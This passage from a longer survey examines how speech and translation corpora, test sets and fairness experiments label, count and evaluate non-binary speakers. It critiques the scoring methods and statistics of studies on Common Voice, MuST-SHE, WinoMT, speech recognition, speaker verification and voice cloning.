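Rounding could explain the zero. The statistics for version 19.0, copied on Hugging Face, give each label's share of the clips to only two decimal places, so up to about 12,000 English clips could appear as 0. The same file shows 0 for speakers in their eighties, and version 25.0 has 55 of them. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* gives 39% undefined, 44% male and 18% female. These whole percentages add up to 101% because of rounding, and a very small group would not show.

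Sheppard and colleagues don't explain whether they counted individual speakers or relied on published statistics like these. All 28 people may have joined or changed their labels after version 22.0. Either way, the zero does not describe Common Voice today.

The newer figures support part of the audit's argument. Sheppard and colleagues use Common Voice to show that collecting more speech doesn't automatically bring in small or stigmatised groups. Common Voice still has a much lower share of trans and non-binary speakers than Casual Conversations v2, at 28 out of 99,724 (0.03%). But most Common Voice speakers gave no gender. Of the 21,830 who did, 17 (0.08%) were non-binary. That is about half the share in the Canadian census and slightly above the share in the census for England and Wales. Volunteers are also fairly young, and the Canadian share was higher among younger people, so non-binary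 people seem to be underrepresented, though by less than the audit suggests.

Even these counts are approximate. The speaker counts for each label add up to about 2,300 more than the total, so some people must appear under more than one label. There is also no row for "intersex", an option Mozilla announced in 2024, and 145 clips with a declared gender don't fit any of the rows.

The amount of speech matters to developers as well as the number of speakers. At the corpus average of 5.3 seconds per clip, the non-binary speakers contributed about 35 minutes of the 3,766 hours.

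### Binary labels in published research

Researchers who use existing corpora inherit their labels. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 Interspeech papers and found that 92 treated sex or gender as binary, 9 used more than two categories and 6 were unclear. They attribute the binary treatment mostly to the datasets. Besides LibriSpeech, they mention IEMOCAP, a corpus for recognising emotion in speech, and aGender, a corpus for guessing age and gender, both of which have only male and female labels.

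Only 12 of the papers fully defined sex or gender, and another 16 did so in part, so better data alone wouldn't have solved every problem. Some researchers who included trans people described them confusingly. One paper listed its participants as 34 male, 35 female and 17 transgender, as if trans people could not also be men or women. Several papers on voice therapy and surgery for trans people did not mention non-binary people at all.

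The reviewers searched for the words "gender" and "sex" and excluded papers that used gender only to balance their data. Gender was therefore part of the analysis in all 107 papers, and their authors had the most reason to think about definitions. Papers that report results for men and women only in passing are unlikely to be more careful. Definitions became more common in the last two or three years of the period, but most papers from 2023 still treated gender as binary.

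### Labels from speakers, annotators and software

All eight corpora in the audit by Sheppard and colleagues use labels that speakers chose for themselves. Speakers can't report their gender accurately if the form has no suitable option. Even a longer list can make them choose between accurate answers, since some speakers in the Palette of Transmasculine Voices described themselves as trans, non-binary and masculine at once.

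Common Voice asks for "Sex or Gender", so a non-binary person could reasonably answer with their sex. Recruitment sites can cause a similar problem before recording begins. Sanchez and colleagues report that Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, requires participants to give the sex on their official documents as male or female, although some countries issue documents marked X. Prolific also has optional questions about gender identity and trans history, which researchers can use to get a better answer.

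Self-reported labels can also be attached to the wrong voice. In *Add Audio Gender Classifier on the Web App with lightweight CNN*, Common Voice user ctatu found that some people let their partners record from the same account, so the partners' recordings carry the account holder's label.

Annotators can catch some of these cases by listening, and can label speakers who left the question blank. For Hugging Face's *Catalan Common Voice v17*, a team of experts labelled the gender and accent of 263 speakers who had each recorded more than 20 minutes of Catalan. The gender labels are in a column called "annotated_gender", so users can at least see that they record perceived gender and not the speakers' own answers.

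Some corpora take gender from public records instead. Attanasio and colleagues report that the gender labels in VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speeches, come from the Parliament's multimedia website. This avoids guessing gender from the voice, but it relies on the website being right and on politicians having made their gender public.

Automatic gender recognition software assigns a gender from a voice or a face. It is the cheapest way to label gender in a large corpus because no one has to listen to the recordings. Twelve of the 107 papers in the Interspeech review were about recognizing gender from voices. A male-or-female classifier mislabels every non-binary speaker and some trans men and women.

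High accuracy scores can hide a gender classifier's mistakes on non-binary speakers. If a developer tests the classifier on recordings labelled only male or female, mislabelling a non-binary speaker never counts as an error. Comparing the classifier with human annotators doesn't help much, since both judge the same voice. If a non-binary person has a low voice, the annotator and the software may both choose "male", but their agreement shows only how the person sounds.

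ctatu proposed adding a small male-or-female classifier to the Common Voice website, where it would run in each contributor's browser and check their voice. This might find shared accounts. However, a trans woman with a low voice would look to the software just like a woman whose husband had borrowed her account, and a non-binary contributor would never match. If Mozilla removed mismatched recordings, it would lose some of the speakers it has fewest of.

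Sanchez and colleagues also worry that a classifier trained to detect sex assigned at birth could out trans people, even if its developers didn't intend it to. They recommend that researchers who can't ask speakers their gender describe the labels as perceived gender. This would stop others from mistakenly using the labels to count non-binary people, though the labels would still be unsuitable for that purpose.

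### Speakers the labels miss

An audit can count only the people who disclosed their gender. In Common Voice 25.0, 77,894 English speakers, or 78%, gave no answer. If non-binary people were as common among them as in the Canadian census, about 109 of them would be non-binary, over six times as many as the 17 with a label. The real number could be higher or lower. Non-binary people may be more likely than others to skip the question, especially where disclosure is dangerous, and the speakers without an answer include some from the old "other" category. Other non-binary people may have chosen "male" or "female" because they weren't out or had recorded their clips before there was a better option.

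Some collections have no labels to audit. Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* announced version 2.0 of a separate corpus of unscripted speech, which had no demographic data. Mozilla planned to add that data in the next release. The gap is more serious for the private collections used to train popular systems. Attanasio and colleagues wanted to examine the gender balance of the speech used to train OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, but neither company had released that information. Those collections may well include non-binary people's voices, but outside researchers cannot count them.

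## What translation and speech translation corpora leave out

A few of the TED talks in the speech translation corpus MuST-C are by people whose TED profiles refer to them as "they", but the translations contain no non-binary forms. Much of the research on gender in speech translation relies on MuST-C or on a test set taken from it, so systems and scoring methods have also been limited to the two genders in its translations.

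### Two versions of every translation

Luisa Bentivogli, Beatrice Savoldi and colleagues built the MuST-SHE test set from MuST-C for *Gender in Danger*. It has 1,062 English–Italian and 1,074 English–French segments from 273 speakers, and it now has a Spanish section too. The team searched MuST-C using patterns based on gender agreement rules and checked the results by hand. They kept a sentence only if the translator had turned a neutral English word into a masculine or feminine one, which excluded sentences translated neutrally throughout.

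A linguist then wrote a second version of each translation with the gender of these words swapped. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the correct Italian is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* and the wrong version is *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. The researchers score a system's output against both versions with BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. The versions differ only in gender, so a higher score against the correct one means the system tends to choose the right forms.

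If a system writes *Sono natə e cresciutə a Mumbai* for a non-binary speaker, the output scores equally badly against both copies, because neither contains *natə* or *cresciutə*. It therefore looks like a poor translation with no gender preference. A neutral version such as *Vengo da Mumbai e ci ho passato l'infanzia* ("I come from Mumbai and spent my childhood there") scores even lower, because it shares fewer words with either copy. Bentivogli and colleagues acknowledge that gender isn't necessarily binary, but they kept to two genders because speech translation data is scarce and existing texts reflect that distinction.

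They used the test set to find out whether systems pick up gender from the voice. They compared a direct system with a cascade, which transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript without access to the voice. For Italian words about a female speaker, the cascade produced the correct feminine form 15.9% of the time and the masculine form 34.5% of the time. For the direct system, the figures were 26.7% and 27.2%. In the remaining cases, the systems produced neither form. The voice helped, but the direct system was still wrong about as often as it was right. A cascade that also received a hand-assigned gender tag did much better, with 43.0% feminine and 10.4% masculine.

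### Speaker labels from TED profiles

A tag therefore worked better than the voice, but MuST-C had no gender labels for training a direct system with tags. Marco Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues added them for *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*. They labeled each speaker by hand, based on the pronouns in the speaker's profile on the TED website. They chose not to use software that guesses gender from pitch, partly because it confuses women with children. Their labels cover 2,294 speakers, 1,569 with "he" and 725 with "she".

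The labels record pronouns, not gender identity. Gaido and colleagues treat the pronouns as the forms that speakers accept in English and would want a translation to match. A non-binary speaker whose profile uses "she" is therefore in the "she" group. Pronouns may be the right basis for choosing Italian endings, but nobody can use these labels to count non-binary speakers.

The team also found speakers whose profiles use "they" and left them out of training. A footnote gives two reasons: there were very few of them, and the human translations in MuST-C did not use gender-neutral wording. The second problem is more serious because finding more such speakers would not have solved it. A system trained on these talks would have learned to describe people who use "they" with masculine or feminine endings, as the translators had.

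Without them, everything the team built afterwards had two settings.

### A tag, or a model for each gender

Gaido and colleagues started from a strong direct system with no information about the speaker except the audio, and adapted it in two ways:

- **One tagged model.** The system receives a "he" or "she" tag with each recording. It converts the tag into a list of numbers, which it learns during training, and uses them while writing the translation. The team tried three places to insert the tag, and the best was at the start of the output.
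- **Two separate models.** The team made two copies of the system and trained each one further on talks by speakers with one pronoun. The user's pronoun then determines which copy does the translating.

The tagged model is easier to maintain and can learn vocabulary from all the talks. Each separate model trains on fewer talks in this last stage, but without examples of the other gender.

The team tested both on the roughly 600 MuST-SHE segments per language in which gender depends only on the speaker. They introduced coverage (the share of annotated words produced in either gender) and gender accuracy (the share of those words in the correct gender) because BLEU can't distinguish a wrong gender ending from a different word choice.

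| System | Coverage, Italian | Accuracy, Italian | Coverage, French | Accuracy, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 56.17% | 56.26% | 62.02% | 56.24% |
| Tagged model | 56.54% | 66.81% | 61.31% | 70.29% |
| Separate models | 58.02% | 87.02% | 62.38% | 86.45% |

Most of the gain came from women's talks. With audio alone, the Italian system got 34% of feminine words and 80% of masculine words right, while the separate models reached 80% and 95%. The gain barely showed in the BLEU score for overall translation quality, which rose from 27.5 to 27.8, because fewer than 3% of the words in the test depend on the speaker's gender.

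The 87% applies only to words that the system produced in one of the two annotated forms. Multiplying by coverage gives 58.02% × 87.02% = 50.5% of all annotated words, up from 31.6% with audio alone. The words outside coverage include some neutral translations. Where a woman said that downhill skiing had "paralyzed" her, the reference uses the feminine *paralizzata*, but all three systems wrote *mi paralizzò* ("it paralysed me"), which does not mark her gender.

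### When the voice and the label disagree

For many trans people, and for non-binary people who use "he" or "she", the important question is whether a system follows the speaker's gender tag when the voice suggests a different gender. MuST-C has almost no speakers suitable for testing this, so Gaido and colleagues simulated the mismatch. They gave every test speaker the opposite tag and treated the gender-swapped copy of the translation as correct. The table compares the results with those for matching tags.

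| Voices | Form requested | Tagged, Italian | Separate, Italian | Tagged, French | Separate, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | feminine | 69.83% | 79.84% | 65.78% | 79.32% |
| Men's | feminine | 45.78% | 64.57% | 45.14% | 59.69% |
| Men's | masculine | 63.72% | 95.05% | 75.00% | 93.80% |
| Women's | masculine | 38.17% | 94.24% | 55.77% | 94.25% |

The tagged model evidently relies on both the tag and the voice. When it received a woman's voice with a "he" tag, 62% of the Italian words it produced in either a masculine or a feminine form were still feminine. A trans man with a high voice could tell this system to use masculine forms and still get mostly feminine ones.

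The separate models did much better. When the voice didn't match the gender they were given, their masculine results barely changed, but their feminine results fell by 15 percentage points in Italian and 20 in French. Gaido and colleagues conclude that these models rely only on the gender they are given, which fits the masculine results but not the feminine ones. A trans woman with a low voice could expect masculine endings on more than a third of the measured words. The test may exaggerate the problem for some people, since it used speakers whose voices matched their pronouns, and many trans and non-binary people have voices somewhere between typical male and female ones.

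Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, found a way to steer the endings without retraining the system on labelled audio. Any translation system also learns which words usually follow one another in the target language, and after training on mostly male speakers, this habit favours the masculine. The method subtracts part of that habit and adds the preferences of a separate language model, trained on text by people who refer to themselves in the requested gender. The system picks the translation *y* with the highest value of:

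log p(y | audio) − a × log p_habit(y) + b × log p_gender(y)

The weights *a* and *b* control how much to remove and add. The team found its training text in web data by searching for sentences such as the Spanish *Soy nueva en esta zona* ("I am new to this area"), in which *nueva* is feminine.

Averaged over Spanish, French and Italian, this raised accuracy for men's voices with feminine forms from 26.1% to 58.1%, slightly better than separate models trained on the same data (54.7%). For women's voices with masculine forms, accuracy reached 70.6%, compared with 83.0% for the separate models. The method also made translation about 40% slower, though the team had not tried to optimise the software. As with the separate models, a low voice still often led to masculine endings when the user had asked for feminine ones.

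### How a voice becomes an ending

Two studies from 2025 help to explain this. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, developed a method for finding the parts of a recording that make a system choose one gender over the other. It works on a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one side and frequency along the other. The software blanks out random patches and measures how the system's relative preference changes, for instance between the Italian *curiosa* and *curioso* ("curious"):

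preference for feminine = p(curiosa) / (p(curiosa) + p(curioso))

If blanking a patch lowers this figure, the patch was pushing the system towards the feminine form. The researchers then blank the most influential patches together and check whether the word's ending changes gender. In their French test, blanking the top 5% of patches turned more than 70% of feminine words masculine, counting only words that the system still produced in one of the two forms. The share of masculine words that turned feminine never rose much above 30%.

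In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti and colleagues applied the method to three languages and found the same imbalance. Blanking up to 20% of the spectrogram flipped 52% to 67% of feminine words, depending on the language, but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. The system seems to default to masculine forms unless something in the audio triggers a feminine one. Non-binary speakers whose voices give no clear signal would therefore probably get masculine endings.

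Conti and colleagues found higher influence scores between 350 and 2,500 hertz, above the range of pitch, which researchers had assumed was the main signal. This band contains the main resonances of the vocal tract, which distinguish vowels and also vary with gender. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly every flip also involved blanking some of its range. But shifting only the pitch would probably not be enough to disguise a speaker's gender.

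The word "I" had the highest influence score in 36% to 46% of the cases that flipped. It has no gender in English, but the speaker's voice can be heard in it, and the system appears to use it to link the speaker to a later word such as "become".

The voice can also outweigh a system's strong preference for one gendered form. In the training data, the masculine *diventato* ("become") made up 57% of all masculine and feminine occurrences. Without audio, the system's preference for it was 85%. With one woman's recording, the preference for the feminine *diventata* was 99%. But no quality of the voice indicates that a speaker wants the gender-neutral *diventatə*.

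These results come from older systems trained only on MuST-C. Conti and colleagues chose them because the makers of newer systems rarely disclose their training data, so what those systems learned can't be compared with the data. The less accurate design in the study relied less on the speaker's voice and more on learned language patterns than the other did. Newer speech models might handle gender differently.

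### What a third tag would need

MuST-C and MuST-SHE have no training translations or test references in the forms that non-binary speakers want. A programmer could add a third gender tag to the tagged model in a few minutes, but the tag would need both to be useful.

A third separate model would be even harder to train, because it would need enough talks of its own. The feminine model had 725 talks, about 136 hours of English–Italian audio, and was still the weaker of the two.

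However, the training recordings don't have to come from non-binary people. A developer could take ordinary talks, rewrite the words about the speaker in neutral Italian or with the schwa, and attach a tag for each style. Pairing each style with every kind of voice would train the system to base these words on the tag rather than the voice. Recordings of non-binary speakers would still be needed for testing, since the mismatch experiment showed that a voice can interfere with a tag.

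Fucci and colleagues also suggest adding a third language model for non-binary forms. It would need only text, which is easier to collect than labelled speech. The search method would find phrases like *sono statə*, where the ending is visible, but not neutral wording, which has no ending to search for. A sentence without gender marks also doesn't show whether its author was avoiding them. Another obstacle is that the system builds its output from a fixed set of word fragments taken from the MuST-C translations, so it may be unable to produce the letter *ə* if that letter never occurs there.

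### Which text test sets accept a neutral answer

Text translation has some test sets with gender-neutral references, GeNTE and mGeNTE, but much of the research uses older sets, which treat neutral translations in contradictory ways.

WinoMT is one of the most widely used test sets for gender bias in machine translation. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). It contains 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. It has no reference translations. Software finds the word for "doctor" in the output, works out its grammatical gender and compares this with the gender of the English pronoun. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020) introduced a speech counterpart, WinoST.

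WinoMT does contain neutral sentences. Of the 3,888, 1,826 are labelled male, 1,822 female and 240 neutral. But if the software detects no gender in the translation, it labels the answer "unknown" and counts it as an error. Chiara Manna and colleagues used this scoring for Italian in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, and their figures show the effect. The TowerInstruct model got 72.9% of masculine and 52.0% of feminine sentences right. If it got none of the neutral ones right, the overall score should be:

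(1,826 × 72.9% + 1,822 × 52.0% + 240 × 0%) / 3,888 = 58.6%

That is the published score, and the same calculation reproduces the overall scores of the other five systems in the comparison. So all six appear to have scored zero, or nearly zero, on the neutral sentences, presumably because no output for them could be scored as correct. A system that handled every masculine and feminine sentence perfectly would still have scored only 93.8%.

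Manna and colleagues also made a version of WinoMT that replaces every gendered pronoun with "they" or "them", to measure which gender a system uses when the source sentence doesn't indicate one. TowerInstruct used the masculine in 75% of cases, and two related models did so in about 85%. These percentages exclude translations with no detectable gender, so a system would get no credit for learning to translate "they" neutrally.

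Reporting neutral translations separately is a simple improvement. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) did this for 704 Hindi sentences modelled on WinoMT, giving the percentage that each system translated into neutral English.

WinoMT can count neutral wording as an error, but *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde et al., 2022), which covers translation from English into eight languages, has the opposite problem. It takes sentences from Wikipedia and pairs each correct reference translation with one in the other gender. A translation counts as wrong only if it contains a word that is in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one. In one Spanish example, the correct reference has *el bibliotecario* ("the librarian", masculine) and the wrong one has *la bibliotecaria*. A translation with *quien atiende la biblioteca* ("whoever staffs the library") would pass, as would one with the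 new form *bibliotecarie* or one that left the librarian out.

Currey and colleagues call the restriction to two genders the main limitation of their work. Their translators produced some neutral wording because the instructions told them not to mark gender where it would be unnatural. In the development data, about 11% of the Italian and Spanish references and 15% of the Hindi ones had no gender marking. The test data contains no such neutral translations because the team required every reference there to be gendered.

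Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) designed *GATE* for systems that offer users alternative translations. Its source sentences give no clue to a person's gender, and its reference translations are masculine and feminine. It later became the basis for Neo-GATE, a test set for new Italian endings (*GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation*, 2024).

The same team's *GATE X-E* (2024), however, pairs each source sentence with feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral translations. It covers translation into English from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". In an earlier version, *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), annotators used singular "they" and chose neutral nouns where these sounded natural. This was relatively easy because English already has a widely accepted neutral pronoun.

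| Test set | Translation | Gender in the source | Reference or expected gender | Treatment of a neutral translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuST-SHE | from English | in the voice or the words | masculine or feminine | outside the accuracy score |
| WinoMT | from English | male, female or neutral | masculine, feminine or neutral | an error if no gender is detected |
| MT-GenEval | from English | male or female | masculine or feminine | usually correct |
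| GATE | from English | not stated | masculine and feminine | no matching reference |
| GATE X-E | into English | not stated | masculine, feminine and neutral | accepted |

### Ambiguous is not the same as non-binary

Annotation schemes could record neutral forms even where a test set has no reference for them. One of the newest, *ConGA*, by Argentina Anna Rescigno, Eva Vanmassenhove and Johanna Monti, does this only in part. It builds on gENder-IT, a version of MuST-SHE that tags individual English words for gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that gENder-IT offers only binary alternatives on the Italian side.

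*ConGA* has three tags for English (masculine, feminine and ambiguous) but only masculine and feminine for Italian. "Ambiguous" means the annotator can't tell the person's gender. There is no tag for someone known to be neither male nor female. The guidelines allow annotators to look up the gender of a well-known public figure, but if that person is non-binary, the closest tag is "ambiguous".

The English tags help measure how often systems add a gender that the original didn't have. Annotators marked 909 of 1,559 English words as ambiguous. When the TowerInstruct model gave an ambiguous person a gender in Italian, it used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times. A second model, mBART, used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. TowerInstruct also changed gender within a sentence, translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* for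 "dry" and the masculine *il bravo* for "nice".

The Italian tags can't show how often the models avoided gender. Annotators leave neutral words untagged, on the grounds that a missing tag is informative. But Italian often drops the subject pronoun, which also leaves an English tag without an Italian match. Nearly 500 English tags per model had no match, and the published counts don't separate neutral translations from dropped pronouns. A word like *statə* would also have no suitable tag. Adding one tag for neutral wording and another for new endings would let annotators record both.

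## Experiments on recognising and synthesising non-binary voices

Speech software can work badly for non-binary people even without gendered words. It may misrecognise their speech, reject their voice at login or produce a poor copy of it. Researchers have run few experiments on this, and suitable speakers are so rare in the available corpora that no group in these experiments had more than 42 people.

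### Speakers labelled "other"

In an early test of speech recognition, Attanasio and colleagues used the "other" label that Common Voice offered until 2024. They ran two multilingual systems, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on recordings in five languages and compared the word error rates for speakers labelled "other" and "male". They expressed each gap relative to the men's error rate:

E = 100 × (φA − φB) / φB

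Here φA is the error rate for "other" speakers and φB is the rate for men. E is zero if the system transcribed both groups equally well, and positive if it made fewer mistakes with men. Error rates of 12% and 10% would give an E of 20%, but so would rates of 2.4% and 2%, a difference few users would notice. The formula is useful for comparing languages, but it doesn't show how much worse a transcript is in practice.

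| Language | "Other" speakers | Male speakers | Gap, Whisper | Gap, SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | 265 | 4.68% | 52.76% |
| German | 17 | 807 | 37.20% | 17.19% |
| English | 33 | 2,262 | 0.00% | 38.70% |
| Spanish | 42 | 1,476 | −2.00% | 11.37% |
| French | 19 | 876 | 5.21% | −0.50% |

Half of the ten gaps are above 10%, and the other half are within about 5% of zero. Whisper did equally well with both groups in English. Whisper in Spanish and SeamlessM4T in French did slightly better with "other" speakers.

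Sheppard and colleagues describe this as significantly worse performance for "other" speakers in every model. That is true of the averages over the five languages (9% for Whisper and 24% for SeamlessM4T), but not of every language. Without German, Whisper's average would be only 2%. Sheppard and colleagues also mistake the numbers of recordings (8 to 86) for numbers of speakers.

The largest gap is in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers in the data, as one would expect if chance played a large part. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 39% gap with SeamlessM4T in English, which has 33 speakers. But Whisper had no gap for the same speakers, so something about their recordings caused trouble only for SeamlessM4T. It could be their voices, their accents, or background noise that Whisper handles better.

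Attanasio and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory. They also checked whether factors such as pitch, speaking rate and vocabulary caused the gaps between men and women, but found no consistent explanation. They had too little data to do the same for "other" speakers. Their scores cover whole recordings, so they don't show whether a system wrote "he" when someone said "they".

### Why 1,000 resamples can't replace more speakers

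The results table gives a significance level of p < 0.05, which is surprising for such small groups. The likely reason is how the test used resampling. Attanasio and colleagues randomly drew 40% of the recordings in the smaller group (about three for a group of eight), drew the same number from the larger group, and calculated both error rates. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the averages with a t-test, which measures a difference against the amount of random variation.

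Suppose, for example, that seven of eight speakers have an error rate of 10%, the same as the men, and the eighth has a broken microphone and an error rate of 50%. The group's average is 15%, five points worse than the men's. A test that compares speakers would give a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the gap itself, so the gap isn't statistically significant.

If we draw three of the eight speakers 1,000 times and treat the 1,000 averages as separate results, the standard error shrinks to about 0.2 points and the gap becomes more than 20 times as large as the standard error. The p-value is tiny, and would be smaller still with 10,000 draws, although the only evidence for the gap still comes from one broken microphone.

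Resampling can be a good way to estimate uncertainty if researchers look at how widely the results spread, but counting each draw as new data is a mistake. A small p-value from a test that does this shows only that the averages differ for these particular recordings, which was already visible, and not that other people in the same group would have the same trouble.

### How many speakers a test needs

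The remedy is to calculate one error rate per person and treat each person as one case, as Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend. They also give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, it is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

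SD is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers within a group, in percentage points. Assume that it is 8 points and that the true gap is 2 points, for instance 10% against 12%:

n = 2 × 7.85 × 64 / 4 ≈ 251 speakers per group

The 8 points are an assumption, and the number of speakers needed depends heavily on it. Herron and colleagues use 15 points in their own example, which they consider reasonable after analysing Meta's Fair-Speech corpus. At 15 points, detecting the same 2-point gap would take about 883 speakers per group. The formula can also give the smallest gap that is reliably detectable with groups of a given size.

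| Speakers per group | Smallest detectable gap if SD is 8 points | Smallest detectable gap if SD is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.2 points | 21.0 points |
| 14 | 8.5 points | 15.9 points |
| 42 | 4.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 251 | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |

A study with 14 speakers per group would more likely than not miss the difference if a system made errors on 10% of men's words and 16% of non-binary people's. So even when a small study finds no statistically significant gap, there may be one large enough to matter.

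Recordings of men and women are plentiful, so researchers can use a very large comparison group. Its average then has almost no random error, which halves the number of non-binary speakers needed. Under the 8-point assumption, about 126 would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. That is far fewer than the nearly 700 cases needed to compare two accuracy rates when each case is either right or wrong, because a speaker's error rate already averages over many words.

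More recordings of the same people help only a little. Herron and colleagues explain that they make the estimate of each person's error rate more precise but don't reduce the differences between people. With 14 speakers, the sample size is still 14 even if each one records an hour of speech.

Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes merge very small groups into an "other" category to get a usable number. They acknowledge that this hides the people in that category. Merging non-binary speakers this way would recreate the problem with Common Voice's old "other" label, since nobody knows how many of the speakers under it were non-binary.

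A large sample can still mislead if the groups differ in some other way. In Fair-Speech, recognition error rates are about twice as high for men as for women, but the men are much more likely to be African American, and recognition systems make more errors with Black speakers. When Herron and colleagues compared people who were alike in every other recorded respect, they no longer found a consistent gender gap. A fair test of non-binary speakers would need comparison speakers of similar age, accent and ethnicity, recorded in similar conditions.

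### Later recognition tests

More recent tests compare only men and women. In *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models*, van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard (2024) ran 651 experiments on Whisper and Meta's MMS models and found a significant gap between men and women in 29% of cases. They reported finding no data annotated for non-binary speakers.

Newer benchmarks cover models that answer questions about audio as well as transcribing it. *AHELM* (2025) found no significant difference between men's and women's speech for most models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with women in one of its tests. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) tests speech recognition on 73 LibriSpeech speakers, 36 of them men, and question answering on recordings labelled male or female. Even these male and female speaker groups are small enough that,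 with about 36 people in each and a spread of 8 points, only gaps above 5 points would be reliably detectable.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) used version 24 of Common Voice, released long after Mozilla had added a non-binary option, but gives error rates for only two genders. The largest Whisper model had an error rate of 11.1% for both genders on Common Voice, but 6.8% for one and 9.0% for the other on Fair-Speech. The gap between men and women can therefore depend on the corpus, so a gap based on a few dozen "other" speakers in a single corpus is weak evidence about non-binary people in general.

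Version 25 of Common Voice has 17 English speakers labelled non-binary, so researchers could now repeat the test by Attanasio and colleagues with a clearer label. Assuming a spread of 8 points again, comparing these speakers with thousands of men would be enough to detect a gap of about 5.4 points, which would rule out a very large problem but not a moderate one.

### Speaker verification after a change of voice

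Speaker verification software checks whether two recordings come from the same person, for example to protect a bank account. It converts each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the software accepts the speaker.

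Developers train speaker recognition software to give similar embeddings to recordings of one person and different embeddings to recordings of different people. This works well as long as people's voices stay roughly the same, but some trans and non-binary people deliberately change theirs. Feminising hormones don't alter the voice, so a trans woman who wants to sound more feminine needs voice training or surgery.

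For *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) recorded three trans-feminine voice teachers, who were also co-authors, each reading six sentences in up to 27 voices. The teachers combined low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance (the effect of the shape of the vocal tract) and weight (a buzzing or rumbling quality linked to the vibrating mass of the vocal folds). The recordings total 14.5 minutes.

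Verification is usually scored by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects the same percentage of genuine users as it accepts of impostors. Two versions of a widely used system, ECAPA-TDNN, had equal error rates between 0.6% and 1.3% on two standard test sets, but 21.5% and 29.0% on the teachers' recordings. The more the settings of two voices differed, the less often the software recognised them as the same person, and with the largest differences it almost never did.

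People found the task hard too. Six listeners without special training judged about 59% of pairs correctly, and the teachers, judging each other's recordings, were right about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The software scored about 78%, but comparing these scores directly overstates its advantage. The listeners heard equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, whereas the researchers scored the software on all possible pairs. About two-thirds of those came from different speakers, so always answering "different" would have scored about 67%.

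Netzorg and colleagues also trained gender classifiers on the embeddings. These were 97% and 99% accurate on a standard corpus. On the three teachers' recordings, the estimated probability that the speaker was male averaged 61% when they spoke with low pitch and resonance, but 25% or 32% when the same teachers spoke with high pitch and resonance.

The experiment shows that a person can change their voice enough to make verification fail. It can't show how often this happens to ordinary trans or non-binary users, because the three participants were experts who were trying to vary their voices as much as possible. Someone whose voice changes over several months could make a new reference recording, if the service allows it, but this would help less for someone who uses one voice at work and another at home.

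### Copying gender-expansive voices

Voice cloning systems copy a voice from a few seconds of audio and can then read any text aloud in that voice. People who speak through a device because of a disability can use voice cloning to get a voice that suits them. A system trained on few non-binary voices might make its copy of one sound more typically male or female than the original.

Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026), in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, tested six voice-cloning systems on 14 gender-expansive speakers (people who do not identify as cisgender) from the MAGES corpus. Sheppard and colleagues describe these speakers as people outside the gender binary, so this is the closest thing to a synthesis test on non-binary voices. The 14 comparison speakers came from GLOBE, a corpus of varied English accents. All had American accents, half were labelled male and half female, and Francis and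 colleagues assumed that most were cisgender.

Each system used about ten seconds of each person's speech to copy their voice and read 15 sentences in it. Sixteen listeners then heard a short sample of the real voice and rated how similar the copies were to it, from 0 to 100. The test included only four speakers from each corpus to keep it short.

| System | Gender-expansive voices | Comparison voices | Difference |
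|---|---|---|---|
| F5TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | +6.9 |
| E2TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | +6.9 |
| CosyVoice2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | +6.5 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | −3.3 |
| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | −12.2 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | −19.0 |

Two systems, XTTS and LinaSpeech, made significantly worse copies of gender-expansive voices than of other voices. Three made significantly better ones, and Zonos showed no significant difference. The differences were larger for the two systems that copied gender-expansive voices worse.

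The significance tests have the same weakness as the resampling. Each group's average comes from 192 ratings (16 listeners × 4 speakers × 3 trials), and the published statistics match a test that treats all 192 as independent, although they cover only four voices. If average ratings varied between voices with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is again an assumption, a test with four voices per group could reliably detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. Of the six, only LinaSpeech comes close to that.

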